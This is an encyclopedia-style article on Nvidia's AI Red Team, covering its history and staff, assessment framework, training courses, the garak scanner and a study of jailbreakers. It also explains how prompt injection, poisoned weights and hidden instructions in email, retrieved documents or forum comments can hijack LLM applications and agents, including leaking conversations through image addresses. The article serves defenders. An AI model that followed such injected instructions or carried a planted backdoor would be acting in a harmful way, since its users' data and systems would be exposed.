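# Nvidia's AI Red Team and the leadership of its product security

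## How the AI Red Team began and how it assesses a system (to 2023)

Nvidia is an American company that designs the graphics processors on which much of the world's artificial intelligence runs. It also releases AI models and the software for building and running them. The security testers and data scientists on its AI Red Team attack Nvidia's own AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before outsiders do. The team also publishes tools, training material and research. Its early work dealt with machine learning in general, and it later turned to large language models (LLMs) and agents. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or code in reply to an input. In an agent, a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

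The phrase "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises in which the red side stood for the Soviet Union, as Will Oremus of the Washington Post recounts in *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue* (2023). Simulated attacks on software go back to the 1960s, according to Shrivastava's Forbes article *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models* (2023). The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Shrivastava that testers can never say a computer system is secure, only that they tried to break it and failed.

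### Why a model needs tests of its own

Most of a machine-learning system is ordinary software. In *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, team members Pearce and Lucas (2023) describe such a system as anything that involves machine learning, including the processes that build the model. The system also includes the web server that passes requests to the model, the store of training data, and any program that acts on the model's output. All of these can have the usual software flaws, such as a missing password or overly broad permissions.

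One example the team often encountered in its own operations is Jupyter, a family of programs in which researchers write and run code through a web browser. By default, a Jupyter server accepts requests only from the computer on which it runs. In Nvidia's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments*, the team warns that users who open the server to a network for convenience may also open it to intruders, and that an intruder with the right credentials can run code inside a researcher's live session. Such an intruder has probably reached the model during training and can damage the finished product. To find these risks, the team made jupysec, a public tool that checks an installation against almost 100 rules. It reports risky settings but does not fix them, because automatic fixes would almost certainly break the user's working environment. It also raises false alarms, because a start-up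 script that connects a researcher to remote storage looks much like one that steals data.

A model can fail even when every server around it is secure. Its behaviour comes from data, so someone who controls some of that data, or only the input, may be able to change the behaviour without breaking into any system. In prompt injection, for example, text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and a conventional security test can miss the problem.

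The worst cases combine flaws in the model and the application. Pearce and Lucas mention applications that pass an LLM's output directly to a command that runs it as code. An attacker who influences that output through prompt injection can then take control of a computer. A tester who looked at only the model or only the application would miss part of the flaw. Pearce and Lucas treat input checking as one layer of defence.

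### When the team was formed

Nvidia worked on machine learning security before it had, or at least mentioned, an AI red team. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks for security analysts. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) credits Nvidia as one of 11 contributing organizations. MITRE's *Contributors* lists four people under Nvidia: Keith Kozo, Christopher Cottrell, Daniel Rohrer and David Reber, who was chief security officer (CSO), responsible for security across the company, until August 2026. It lists Will Pearce under Microsoft.

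Nvidia's next known step was MintNV, a practice environment in which the learner gets past a machine-learning defence and takes over a computer. Nvidia's Product Security Team announced it in *Learning to Defend AI Deployments Using an Exploit Simulation Environment*, which is undated but refers to the Threat Matrix and to a company report for 2020. (Product security means keeping what a company sells or releases free of exploitable flaws, as distinct from guarding its own offices and networks.) The team thanked Pearce, who was still at Microsoft, for help with the machine learning, and did not mention an AI red team.

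The name was in use by 2022, when Swiss Cyber Storm's conference biography *Will Pearce* placed Pearce on "the AI Red Team at Nvidia". In August 2022 the team and the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran a competition at the DEF CON 30 hacking conference. The competition had 22 challenges and drew over 3,000 people from more than 70 countries. The organizers later wrote in Nvidia's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* that the team "has been expanding", which suggests that it was not brand new.

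The team therefore existed by August 2022, about ten months before Pearce and Lucas published their introduction on June 14, 2023. The introduction was the first full public account of the team's method, but the Jupyter article had already described the team's job before a conference in March 2023. None of these documents gives a founding date. A formation between late 2020 and mid-2022 fits them best, though a small group could have worked earlier without a public name.

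The early members came from security and data science. Pearce had led a red team for machine learning at Microsoft. Joseph Lucas had served at US Cyber Command, as Nvidia's *Joseph Lucas* records, and helped design the DEF CON competition. Lucas had begun writing practice challenges because there were few ways to keep practising after a workshop on attacking models. Rich Harang, a statistician who had spent years working on malware detection, joined Nvidia in August 2022 as its principal security architect for AI, according to Harang's résumé, *Richard E. Harang, Ph.D*. It describes work with security teams across the company but does not list membership of the AI Red Team.

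Only Pearce has a documented claim to have led the team, and sources differ on Pearce's title. SANS's *Will Pearce*, a biography from a security training organization, lists Pearce as AI Red Team Lead at both Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, while Nvidia's *Will Pearce* gives the title as Senior Security Researcher. Pearce may have led the work without holding the title of lead. By May 2024, Pearce had left to co-found Dreadnode, a start-up that builds practice ranges for AI security, according to AI Village's *Leadership Team*.

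There is no clear record of a successor. Witts (2025), in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, described the team as led by Harang and Rebecca Lynch, who were presenting its research at a conference. But Nvidia's *Becca Lynch* lists Lynch as a researcher on the team, and Harang does not claim to lead it either, so Witts may have mistaken the speakers for the team's leaders. Nvidia also has a "Red Team operations lead", Dylan Makowski, but Nvidia's *Dylan Makowski* does not connect that job with the AI team.

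### Daniel Rohrer and the reporting line

Outside accounts link the team more closely with Rohrer than with any other executive. He is vice president of Product Security Architecture and Research, and he joined the company as an intern more than 27 years ago, according to Nvidia's *Daniel Rohrer*. He spent much of his career on software for graphics processors and on operating-system kernels. He set up the organization that develops Nvidia's GPU software for new chips, and he sits on the company's AI Ethics Review Committee. In a 2024 candidate statement for the board of the standards body OASIS, he called for wider access to computing power and closer work between security, safety, ethics and social science.

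Rohrer's main public argument is that AI security is largely existing security practice applied in a new setting. In *AI Leadership Insights Securing Large Language Models*, an interview with Vizard, he began with controls that any web service needs: checks on users' identity, limits on what each user may see, and protection against floods of requests. He counted data poisoning, back doors and prompt injection as new. Asked for one piece of advice, he told organizations to manage their datasets as carefully as source code, since few would put arbitrary code from the web straight into a product.

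He also favours several cheap defences over one expensive one. Simple checks can come first, followed by guardrails, which are filters or rules that check a model's inputs or outputs, and then a small model that filters out toxic text. These layers help when something goes wrong, because retraining a very large model is slow and expensive. Rohrer compared the problem to a flawed web application that has to stay online. A filter in front of it can block the known attack while engineers prepare a fix. He named Nvidia's own NeMo Guardrails as one guardrail product, so this is advice from a vendor as well as a practitioner. He conceded that nobody had yet settled the best way to remove bad data from a trained model.

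Rohrer also worried about models spreading from one company to another. If 300 organizations build on a model that someone has tampered with, each inherits the problem. He wanted a record linking each dataset to the models trained on it and to later retrained versions, so that defenders could quickly find every affected copy.

Whether the AI Red Team reports to Rohrer is less certain. Shrivastava wrote that Forbes had spoken to "the leaders of AI red teams" at four companies, and Rohrer is the only Nvidia employee in the article. He discussed Nvidia's approach to red teaming there, including crash courses for other companies, and in the Vizard interview he used "we" when describing training at the Black Hat security conference. Nvidia published the team's account of a Black Hat course in 2023. Rohrer plausibly heads the wider organization that includes the team, but Forbes's collective description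 of its interviewees is weak evidence that the team reports to him.

Other details suggest otherwise or are inconclusive. Pearce and Lucas place the team "under the banner of information security", which could mean either product security or the defence of the company's own networks. They direct questions to a threat operations mailbox, whereas the Product Security Team gave the address for product security incidents when it released MintNV. Reber, as CSO, told IT Brew in *Nvidia collaborating with cybersecurity firms offers path forward for AI stack* (2025) that "we have our internal AI red team", but a security chief might say that of any group in the company. None of these sources names the team's manager.

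### The 2023 assessment framework

Pearce and Lucas offer their framework as a common set of categories for findings, whoever made them. Governance, risk and compliance (GRC), the function that sets a company's security requirements and checks that its departments meet them, is at the top, and the development of the model is at the bottom. The testers' methods connect the two, so a flaw in one server can be traced to a business risk and to the stages of development it affects.

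They sort the risks into three categories:

- **Technical risk:** a vulnerability or other shortcoming lets someone compromise the system or the process behind it.
- **Reputational risk:** the model performs or behaves in a way that reflects badly on the company.
- **Compliance risk:** the system breaks a rule, such as European data-protection law, and the company faces fines or loses business.

One event can fall into all three. A technical flaw may lead to a breach, the breach may embarrass the company, and the law may require it to notify the people affected.

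The development lifecycle has eight phases. In ideation, the developers discuss what they need. They then collect data, process it, train the model and evaluate it for accuracy, robustness and other qualities. Deployment puts the model to use, perhaps in a vehicle or behind a web interface. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and the company retires it at end-of-life. Each phase depends on the one before, so damage in one phase tends to spread to later ones.

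For that reason, Pearce and Lucas want security boundaries between the phases. Their example is the pickle, a Python file format commonly used to store models, which can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. Researchers could keep using pickles during development, while the company blocks them everywhere else and converts finished models to ONNX, a format less prone to this problem. They admit that avoiding pickles altogether would be better and call this a compromise. They also accept the use of tools such as MLflow, which tracks experiments and requires no login by default, but say that teams need to know this and restrict network access to it.

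The assessment itself has four phases, and the framework allows a different team to take each one.

| Assessment phase | What the testers examine | Who has the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | What an attacker can find out about the system | Existing offensive security teams |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Traditional flaws in software and infrastructure | Existing offensive security teams |
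| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference and poisoning | Machine-learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Malicious uses, bias, and models that do not fit the setting in which people use them | Responsible AI teams |

For reconnaissance, the red team relies on two public catalogues of attackers' techniques, ATT&CK for computer systems generally and ATLAS for machine learning. MITRE describes ATLAS as modelled on ATT&CK and drawn from real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research.

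Nvidia's own team prefers to keep all these skills in one group or in neighbouring ones. Pearce and Lucas report that its security testers had contributed to academic papers and that its data scientists had received credit for CVEs (entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws). This is some evidence that combining the skills works. However, the introduction contains no results from assessments of Nvidia products, so outsiders can judge what the framework covers but not how many flaws the team has found with it.

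### Five attacks on models

The five model vulnerabilities come from academic research, and the introduction lists them without definitions. Extraction is copying a model, or enough of it to be useful, by studying its answers. Evasion is changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a fraudster rewords an email to pass a filter. Inversion is using a model's outputs to reconstruct some of its training data. Membership inference is determining whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for instance, that a person was a patient at a certain clinic. Poisoning is corrupting the training data or process so that the model learns what the attacker wants.

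The DEF CON competition had already turned some of these into exercises. In one, competitors could send images to a classifier and see only its answers. The task was to find training images by membership inference, and together those images spelled out a password. Some competitors generated images at random, while others correctly guessed that the developers had used EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. One competitor solved the exercise by inversion instead, so the categories overlap in practice.

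In another exercise, competitors received a poisoned image-cropping model and had to recreate the sample that had poisoned it. There were more than 800 billion possibilities, and nobody succeeded in a month. The organizers then hinted that the colours probably came from the default palettes of a popular plotting program. This cut the possibilities to hundreds of thousands, and a competitor finished within hours.

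### An open storage bucket

Pearce and Lucas end with scenarios for discussion. In one, a company has left a storage bucket, a container for files in a cloud service, open to the public. The bucket holds production models, and someone has got in and changed files. Pearce and Lucas leave the answer to the reader, but their categories provide a fairly direct way to reach it.

Reconnaissance comes first and covers how a stranger could find the bucket and what they could learn from its files about the company's other systems. The technical vulnerability is the bucket's permissions, and the security team can close access at once. It must also assume that the changed files may contain code. If the models are pickles, any server that has loaded one may be compromised, so the team has to investigate those servers too.

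Machine-learning researchers need to examine the model separately. An intruder could have altered its internal values to plant a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, much as poisoning can. Closing the bucket would not remove that behaviour, and the earlier evaluation would not rule it out, because it tested a different file. The intruder may also have downloaded the models, which achieves the aim of extraction without querying them and lets the intruder practise evasion attacks in private. A DEF CON competitor did something similar after working out that one challenge used a version of MobileNet, a publicly available model.

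The responsible AI team would then ask how the altered model could have affected the people who relied on it. The damage occurs at the deployment stage of the lifecycle, but it also affects training if the bucket held data too, and monitoring, which should have detected a change in the model's behaviour. The technical risk becomes a reputational one if customers received bad outputs. It also becomes a compliance risk if the files contained personal data, and GRC staff would have to establish whether the company must notify anyone.

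Pearce and Lucas also ask who is responsible for the models and whether that person would know if one had changed. To restore a clean copy, the owner must be able to tell which copy is clean. A cryptographic signature, made when the model passes evaluation and checked each time a server loads it, would expose any later change. Harang reports leading Nvidia's part in the effort to start the Open Source Security Foundation's AI Model Signing Initiative, a cross-industry project for signing models.

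## What the team taught about testing language models, 2023 to 2025

The framework that Pearce and Lucas described requires testers who understand both software and models, and in 2023 there were few of them. That year, the AI Red Team taught a two-day course for security professionals at the Black Hat USA conference. Nvidia observed afterward that companies were asking security teams to check AI products without the skills for the job. The course began with NumPy, a Python library for large arrays of numbers, and went on to the five attacks in the team's framework, with a further module on how to assess a system. The last module applied all of this to LLMs. Students took home over 20 Jupyter notebooks and 200 slides. They came from many industries, and the team judged that most were only beginning to adopt or secure machine learning.

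In 2024 Nvidia taught the course with Dreadnode, the start-up that Pearce had left Nvidia to co-found. Nvidia (2024) lists a wider audience, from data scientists and security engineers to chief information security officers. In the labs, students altered images to fool a classifier, extracted training data, poisoned a dataset and tried prompt injection. Nvidia's training institute offers a self-paced version. Nvidia's accounts of the two courses contain no figures on how well students could test a system afterwards.

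Harang gave a talk at the same conference on what the company had learned from a year of attacking LLMs. In the slides, *Practical LLM Security* (2024), Harang credits Nvidia's Product Security group and AI Red Team with helping to test and secure dozens of LLM systems. TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) reported that two of the biggest problems were insecure plug-ins and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads. Harang advised finding the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of an application, tracing all data that crosses them, and giving each part only the access it needs. Harang also warned that someone can get a model to output any data it can access.

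Rohrer spoke at Black Hat about securing AI data centres. A few days later, at the DEF CON AI Village, Nvidia's Leon Derczynski and Erick Galinkin demonstrated garak, a free program that sends a model a large collection of known attacks and reports which ones work. It had just under 120 attack probes at the time, and they used it on models from several sources, including Nvidia. Derczynski heads the garak project, according to Nvidia's *Leon Derczynski*.

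### A study of people who attack language models

Garak automates attacks that people have already found. To learn how people find them, Derczynski and two academic researchers interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked LLMs into abnormal outputs (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025, *Summon a demon and bind it*). They held the interviews by video in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They first approached people who were prominent in online discussions of jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its restrictions, and then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included members of professional red teams, academics, artists, hobbyists and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

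The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. They then reviewed 1,603 minutes of recordings and marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 labels. They grouped the labels into 16 categories, leaving some unsorted, and reread the material to work out how the categories were related. One of the three authors was first an interviewee and later helped label the other interviews. This gave the analysis an insider's knowledge but made it less independent of the people it described.

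Inie and colleagues identified five features of what they decided to call LLM red teaming:

- People look for a model's limits, often by trying to get something its creators did not want.
- They mean no harm.
- They work by hand.
- They depend on one another's ideas, even when they belong to no formal team.
- They have an "alchemist mindset", trying combinations without knowing why any of them works.

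Two of these features partly reflect what the researchers chose to study. They recruited people who shared their attacks openly, which made criminals unlikely to appear in the sample, and they studied only manual attacks. They also chose the name "red teaming". Only four participants used it, while six called the activity prompt engineering.

The researchers counted 12 strategies and 35 techniques, with one technique appearing under two strategies, and sorted them into five categories. Language strategies change the form of the text, and rhetorical strategies use persuasion much as one would with a person. Possible-worlds strategies involve describing a setting with different rules. Fictionalizing strategies rely on familiar genres or characters, and stratagems involve exploiting how models work or asking the model itself for help.

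A study like this can show that a method exists, even if only one person used it, but not how common the method is or how often it succeeds. The researchers measured no success rates and made no statistical predictions, and 28 people from a few online communities do not represent attackers in general. One participant could not remember a model that had resisted attack, but that recollection is not a measured success rate. Many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the study appeared. The categories have lasted better, since the researchers found that later classifications by other groups largely overlapped with theirs.

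### How red teaming affects a model's release

The study influenced Nvidia's own, more orderly definition. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which Nvidia published in February 2025, describes the work as systematic testing of models, and of systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour. Security red teaming looks for ways to expose data, tamper with a system or make it unavailable, and calls for a traditional security background. Content red teaming looks for offensive, unsafe or otherwise unwanted outputs, and testers usually need ethics or legal experts to judge what they find.

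Nvidia has an "LLM red team" as well as the AI Red Team, and both look for problems that other checks have missed. Nvidia does not explain how they divide the work. Their findings help the company decide whether to release a model, and if the model falls short, Nvidia postpones the release until developers have improved it. The results also go into Model Card++, Nvidia's expanded documentation for its models. Nvidia can store exploits that testers find in garak and try them on other models. The company does not name any model it has held back or give a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how often red teaming has changed a decision.

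Nvidia uses human testers because a fixed set of test prompts can reveal weaknesses but cannot establish that a model is secure. A developer can patch a model against a public benchmark, or train on it, and score perfectly while new attacks still work. A red teamer who makes a model fail once has proved that the failure is possible. Testers also consider how much effort it took, since a harm that appears after one sentence is often more worrying than one that takes a long, complicated conversation. But Inie and colleagues point out that a model that reveals sensitive information after twenty turns is still a significant risk, because nobody knows how soon it will happen next time.

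### The frontier risk framework

Red teaming is one part of a wider process for judging risk. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of that process that Nvidia has applied since August 2025. An earlier version was public by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements* (2025) listed it among 12 companies' policies.

At the design stage, Nvidia rates a product's model risk from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest rating determines how much oversight the product gets.

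| Rating | Examples that lead to this rating | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail; machine translation | Engineers record evaluation results |
| MR2 | Education; text generation | Engineers record evaluation results |
| MR3 | Healthcare; molecule discovery | Engineers also record safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | Defence; biometric identification | Detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
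| MR5 | Undefined capabilities; agents that act without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the AI ethics committee |

Nvidia can lower a model's rating from MR5 to MR4 by evaluating it under well-defined conditions and then using technical restrictions to confine it to those conditions. Ordinary safeguards do not lower the rating.

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score:

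Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other values from 0.5 to 2, so scores range from 1 to 64. Hazards that are harder to detect or predict get higher values. Engineers then estimate how much their safeguards reduce the score. In a sample entry, the score for disinformation produced by hostile prompts falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of requests and add a hidden watermark. No combination of the permitted values gives 49 (the nearest possible score is 48), so the entry illustrates the format rather than a real calculation.

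Simkin and colleagues list four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Red teamers try to induce harmful outputs and attack each guardrail separately. Garak is a "highest-priority assessment" before release.

The framework defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was not developing any. That may no longer be true. Nvidia has since formed a coalition to develop open frontier models, and Nvidia (2026) describes its Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, as "frontier-scale". But that phrase may refer only to size, and a model that only equalled the best would not meet the framework's definition.

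Nvidia's framework scored poorly in an outside evaluation, as did most of its peers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia scored 16%, against a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%.

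| Area | Nvidia | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 23% | 20% |

Stelling and colleagues called the scoring formula sophisticated but found no clear connection between it and scenarios of how harm might occur. Nvidia also scored below 10% on defining how much risk it would accept. This is a serious gap, because engineers can calculate a hazard score of 5 or 48 but have no published limit to compare it with. Nvidia got no credit for internal audit, and it mentions testing for "emerging risks" but describes no process for discovering new kinds of risk. Its 75% on risk culture was the highest score of all, helped by its safety drills and its interviews with engineers about early warning signs.

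The evaluators scored only what each company's framework commits it to do. Nvidia's score therefore does not reflect AI Red Team assessments that the framework leaves out, or whether Nvidia keeps its promises. The low marks are better evidence that Nvidia's public commitments are vague than that its testing is weak. The scores also involve judgement, and the evaluators' organization, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

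### Three common flaws in LLM applications

The team published its most practical advice in October 2025, in *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*. The advice was based on several years of assessments of dozens of applications, and Nvidia identified three findings as the most significant.

One of the most serious flaws, which Pearce and Lucas had warned of in 2023, is that applications run code written by a model without isolating it, so an attacker can take them over by prompt injection. Developers often start by having the model write code for a simple task, such as drawing a chart, and then extend this to calculations, database queries or data analysis. Guardrails may not stop an attack, because the attacker can disguise the instructions in several layers.

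The flaw persisted after more than two years of public warnings. The team advises developers to avoid executing the model's output. Instead, the application can work out which action the output calls for and match it to a list of functions the developer has approved. If the application must run new code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact.

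In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a store of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. The team also found that users sometimes receive information from documents they have no right to see. The original permissions may have been wrong, or the application may have copied the documents using an account that could read everything. Changes in permissions can also take time to reach the copy. The remedy is to check how the application gets access on each user's behalf, preferably during design.

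RAG is also risky when too many people can add to the store. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who can email that user can get text to the model, including hidden instructions. Blocking all outside messages would defeat the purpose of an assistant that summarizes the day's email. The team suggests letting users exclude external email or search it separately, and letting them choose whether to search their own documents, their organization's or everyone's. Guardrails can check that the retrieved text is relevant to the question. For subjects such as human resources, a company can keep an authoritative collection that few people can edit.

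The third finding is that applications display links and images from a model's output as live content. A browser loads an image by sending a request to the image's address. An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to make the model produce an image address that contains part of the user's conversation, and the browser then sends that text to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. A link can send the same text if the user clicks it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described this problem in mid-2023, and the team was still finding it in 2025.

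Developers can allow images only from a list of safe sites and show the full address of a link before anyone opens it. They can strip links and formatting code from the output or, as a last resort, turn off live content. These measures close the route by which the data leaves, but they do not prevent the prompt injection.

Nvidia does not say how many applications had each flaw, so the selection depends on the team's judgement. The applications the team tested may not be typical of those elsewhere.

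### Whether a model can have a CVE

All three remedies change the application, not the model. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which Nvidia published in September 2025, applies similar reasoning to the public catalogue of software flaws. Nvidia's page *Rich Harang* lists the article among Harang's posts. A CVE entry identifies a specific weakness that violates a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so that users can find out whether it affects them and fix it. Before giving a model an entry, Nvidia would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates one of those properties. It would also ask whether an entry for that particular model would help users fix the problem or only repeat that all models are open to that type of attack.

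Nvidia thinks the answers almost always count against an entry. Someone who copies a model by querying it is usually exploiting a service that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. When a model reveals training data or misjudges an altered image, it is still working as trained, and the application should restrict or detect the hostile queries. If opening a model file runs malicious code, the flaw is in the file format or the software that loads it. Nvidia compares these cases to SQL injection, in which a careless web application passes an intruder's commands to a database. The application needs the fix because the database is working as designed.

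The exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training. That behaviour is stored in a particular file of weights, the numbers a model learns. Other people can identify the file and reproduce the behaviour, so a CVE might help them. Even then, Nvidia often prefers checks on where data and models came from.

The strongest opposing case starts from much the same facts. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that existing ways of sharing vulnerability information assume flaws that a patch or a change of settings can fix. Poisoning and evasion exploit how a model processes information, so they fall outside CVE, and the company wants to modernize vulnerability sharing to cover such threats. *No CVE, No Problem*, by Zafran, another security company, calls the gap a dangerous blind spot. Zafran agrees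 that CVE works for ordinary software in AI systems, but adds that an AI failure may originate in the weights, the data, the tools or the settings, which makes it hard to give the failure a single entry.

Both sides accept that CVE is a poor fit for most attacks on models, but they disagree about whether defenders need some other shared record of those attacks. Nvidia would handle them through application design, monitoring and supply chain checks, and it sees little use in cataloguing a model's statistical properties. Its critics think defenders will miss threats that no common system reports. Nvidia releases models that could receive entries in such a record, and the other two companies sell security products, so all three have a commercial interest in the question.

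Inie and colleagues' interviews give the critics some support. One participant said another experimenter had noticed that a well-known form of prompt injection did not seem to work on Anthropic's model, and participants saw attacks stop working from week to week as developers updated their models. If models differ this much, a record of which versions fail could help a customer choose between them. That record could be kept outside CVE. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance already runs a separate AI Vulnerability Database, which Simkin and colleagues list among the sources for Nvidia's own catalogue of hazards.

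## From chatbots to agents: the team's work in 2025 and 2026

A chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions can mislead its user or leak information. An agent can do more damage, because its output leads to actions such as sending an email, buying something or moving a robot. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, presented at the Black Hat conference, Lynch and Harang (2025) warned developers that attackers may be able to control the model behind an agent. Developers should therefore be very careful about which tools the agent can use.

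Direct and indirect prompt injection both work because an LLM does not firmly separate its instructions from the data it reads. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and usually affects only their own session, while indirect injection can affect other people's sessions. Once untrusted text has entered an agent, an attacker may control any action that follows.

### Four levels of autonomy

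In February 2025 Harang and Martin Sablotny, a security architect for AI at Nvidia, published *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which ranks such systems on a scale of how hard it is to predict where untrusted data will go.

| Level | How the system works | Recommended safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0: inference API | One request leads to one call to one model | Ordinary security for a web service |
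| 1: deterministic | One request leads to several calls in a fixed order | Trace the data by hand and order the steps to keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools |
| 2: weakly autonomous | At fixed points, a model can choose whether or how to call a tool or another model | List the possible paths, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |
| 3: fully autonomous | A model freely chooses tools, revises its plan and decides when to stop | Clean untrusted data, track where it spreads, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |

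A Level 2 assistant might read a customer's email and then choose, at one fixed point, between looking up an order and passing the message to an employee. The email is untrusted, but the developer has only two paths to check. If the order tool can also issue refunds, an employee could approve each one. An assistant that could keep searching, change its plan and decide when it had finished would be at Level 3. Its loops would create too many paths for anyone to list in advance.

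Taint tracing tracks the spread of untrusted data. When such data enters a run, the system marks the run and then blocks sensitive tools or asks the user to authorize them again. At Levels 1 and 2, developers can work out beforehand which steps the data could affect, but at Level 3 a loop can carry it to almost any part of the system, which makes complete tracing nearly impossible. Harang and Sablotny still recommend taint tracing where feasible, with manual approval of every sensitive action as a last resort.

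From the company's early assessments, Harang and Sablotny concluded that most of the risk lies in the tools, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. A fully autonomous agent with no sensitive tools can do little worse than misinform people. Even a simple workflow needs care if it handles payments. They therefore assess the tools separately from the level of autonomy. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has a similar scale that combines the two, giving a quicker but less detailed estimate of risk.

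### The AI Kill Chain

In September 2025, Nvidia set out how an attack on an AI application unfolds and where defenders can stop it. Nvidia's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* adapts the Cyber Kill Chain, an established model of how intruders work. Its starting assumption is that prompt injection will happen. There are five stages, with a loop before the last one:

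1. Recon: the attacker studies the system's data sources, tools and guardrails. Defenders can restrict access, remove revealing details from error messages and watch for probing.
2. Poison: the attacker places harmful input where the model will process it. Defenders can clean or rephrase incoming data and monitor what enters the document store.
3. Hijack: the model processes the input, and its output begins to serve the attacker. Defenders can keep trusted and untrusted data apart, and check that each use of a tool matches the user's request.
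4. Persist: the harmful text stays in a conversation, a memory or a shared database. Defenders can clean data before storing it, record where it came from and let users delete the system's memories.
5. Iterate and pivot (the loop, mainly in agents): the attacker changes the agent's goals or spreads to other data and users. Defenders can limit its tools, keep checking its plans and require approval for any wider access.
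6. Impact: the output changes files, moves money, sends messages or leaks data. Defenders can give each tool narrow permissions, require approval for sensitive actions and remove dangerous content from the output.

Nvidia illustrates this with an application that answers questions using internal documents and comments from a public forum. An attacker hides instructions in a comment, and the application copies the comment into its document store. When another user asks about the same topic, the model reads the comment and prepares internal information for the attacker. The user's browser then sends that information out as it displays the answer.

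Cleaning the forum comments might stop this attack early. If that failed, processing public and internal text in separate model calls could still keep secrets out of the hijacked call. Removing web addresses from the answer would block the final route for a leak. The loop does not apply here because Nvidia treats this application as Level 1. However, the autonomy scale lists one of Nvidia's document-search templates at Level 2. The two may differ in whether a model decides when to search.

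Nvidia does not report how often each defence works. The framework is more useful for finding places to put defences than for choosing between them.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

In October 2025, the team advised developers to avoid running code written by a model, but a coding agent has to run code to test it. Team posts listed on Nvidia's *AI Red Team* page explain how attackers can turn AI coding tools against the developers who use them.

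In January 2026 the team set out its remedies in Nvidia's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. It considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to approved destinations, so that an attacker cannot easily extract data or take remote control.
- Block changes to files outside the agent's workspace, since the computer runs some of those files automatically.
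- Block the agent from changing its own configuration files, even inside the workspace and even if the user approves. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

The operating system should enforce these rules. A coding application can inspect a command before it starts, but it cannot monitor any programs that the command launches. An attacker can therefore use an approved tool to run a forbidden one. Controls in the operating system cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

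Many products ask the user to approve each action. The team warns that people who see constant requests may start approving them without reading them. It suggests letting the agent work freely inside its workspace, apart from the configuration files, and allowing a few named exceptions. The agent would have to ask about anything else, and the user could not override company-wide bans on access to critical files. One approval should never cover later requests, because an attacker could exploit permission given for a legitimate task.

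The team also recommends six further controls:

- Limit which files the agent can read outside its workspace.
- Put the whole coding application in the sandbox, including its extensions.
- Give the sandbox its own operating-system kernel, usually through a virtual machine.
- Ask for new approval each time an action would break the isolation rules.
- Supply only the passwords and keys that the current task needs.
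- Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly, so that secrets and old code do not build up.

These measures limit what a hijacked agent can reach but do not address mistakes in its code, which the team leaves to the user. At least one outside organization, Dartmouth, has adopted the advice, and its help page *Securing Agentic Workflows* credits the team's guidance.

### What the team found in deployed agents

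By July 2026 the team had spent six months testing agents, from simple coding tools to always-on digital assistants. Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports four recurring failures that the team found.

The most common problem was a lack of access control. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so the testers could use that person's access and often collect the credentials too. The team advises limiting each agent to named users and giving it no more access than the person using it has.

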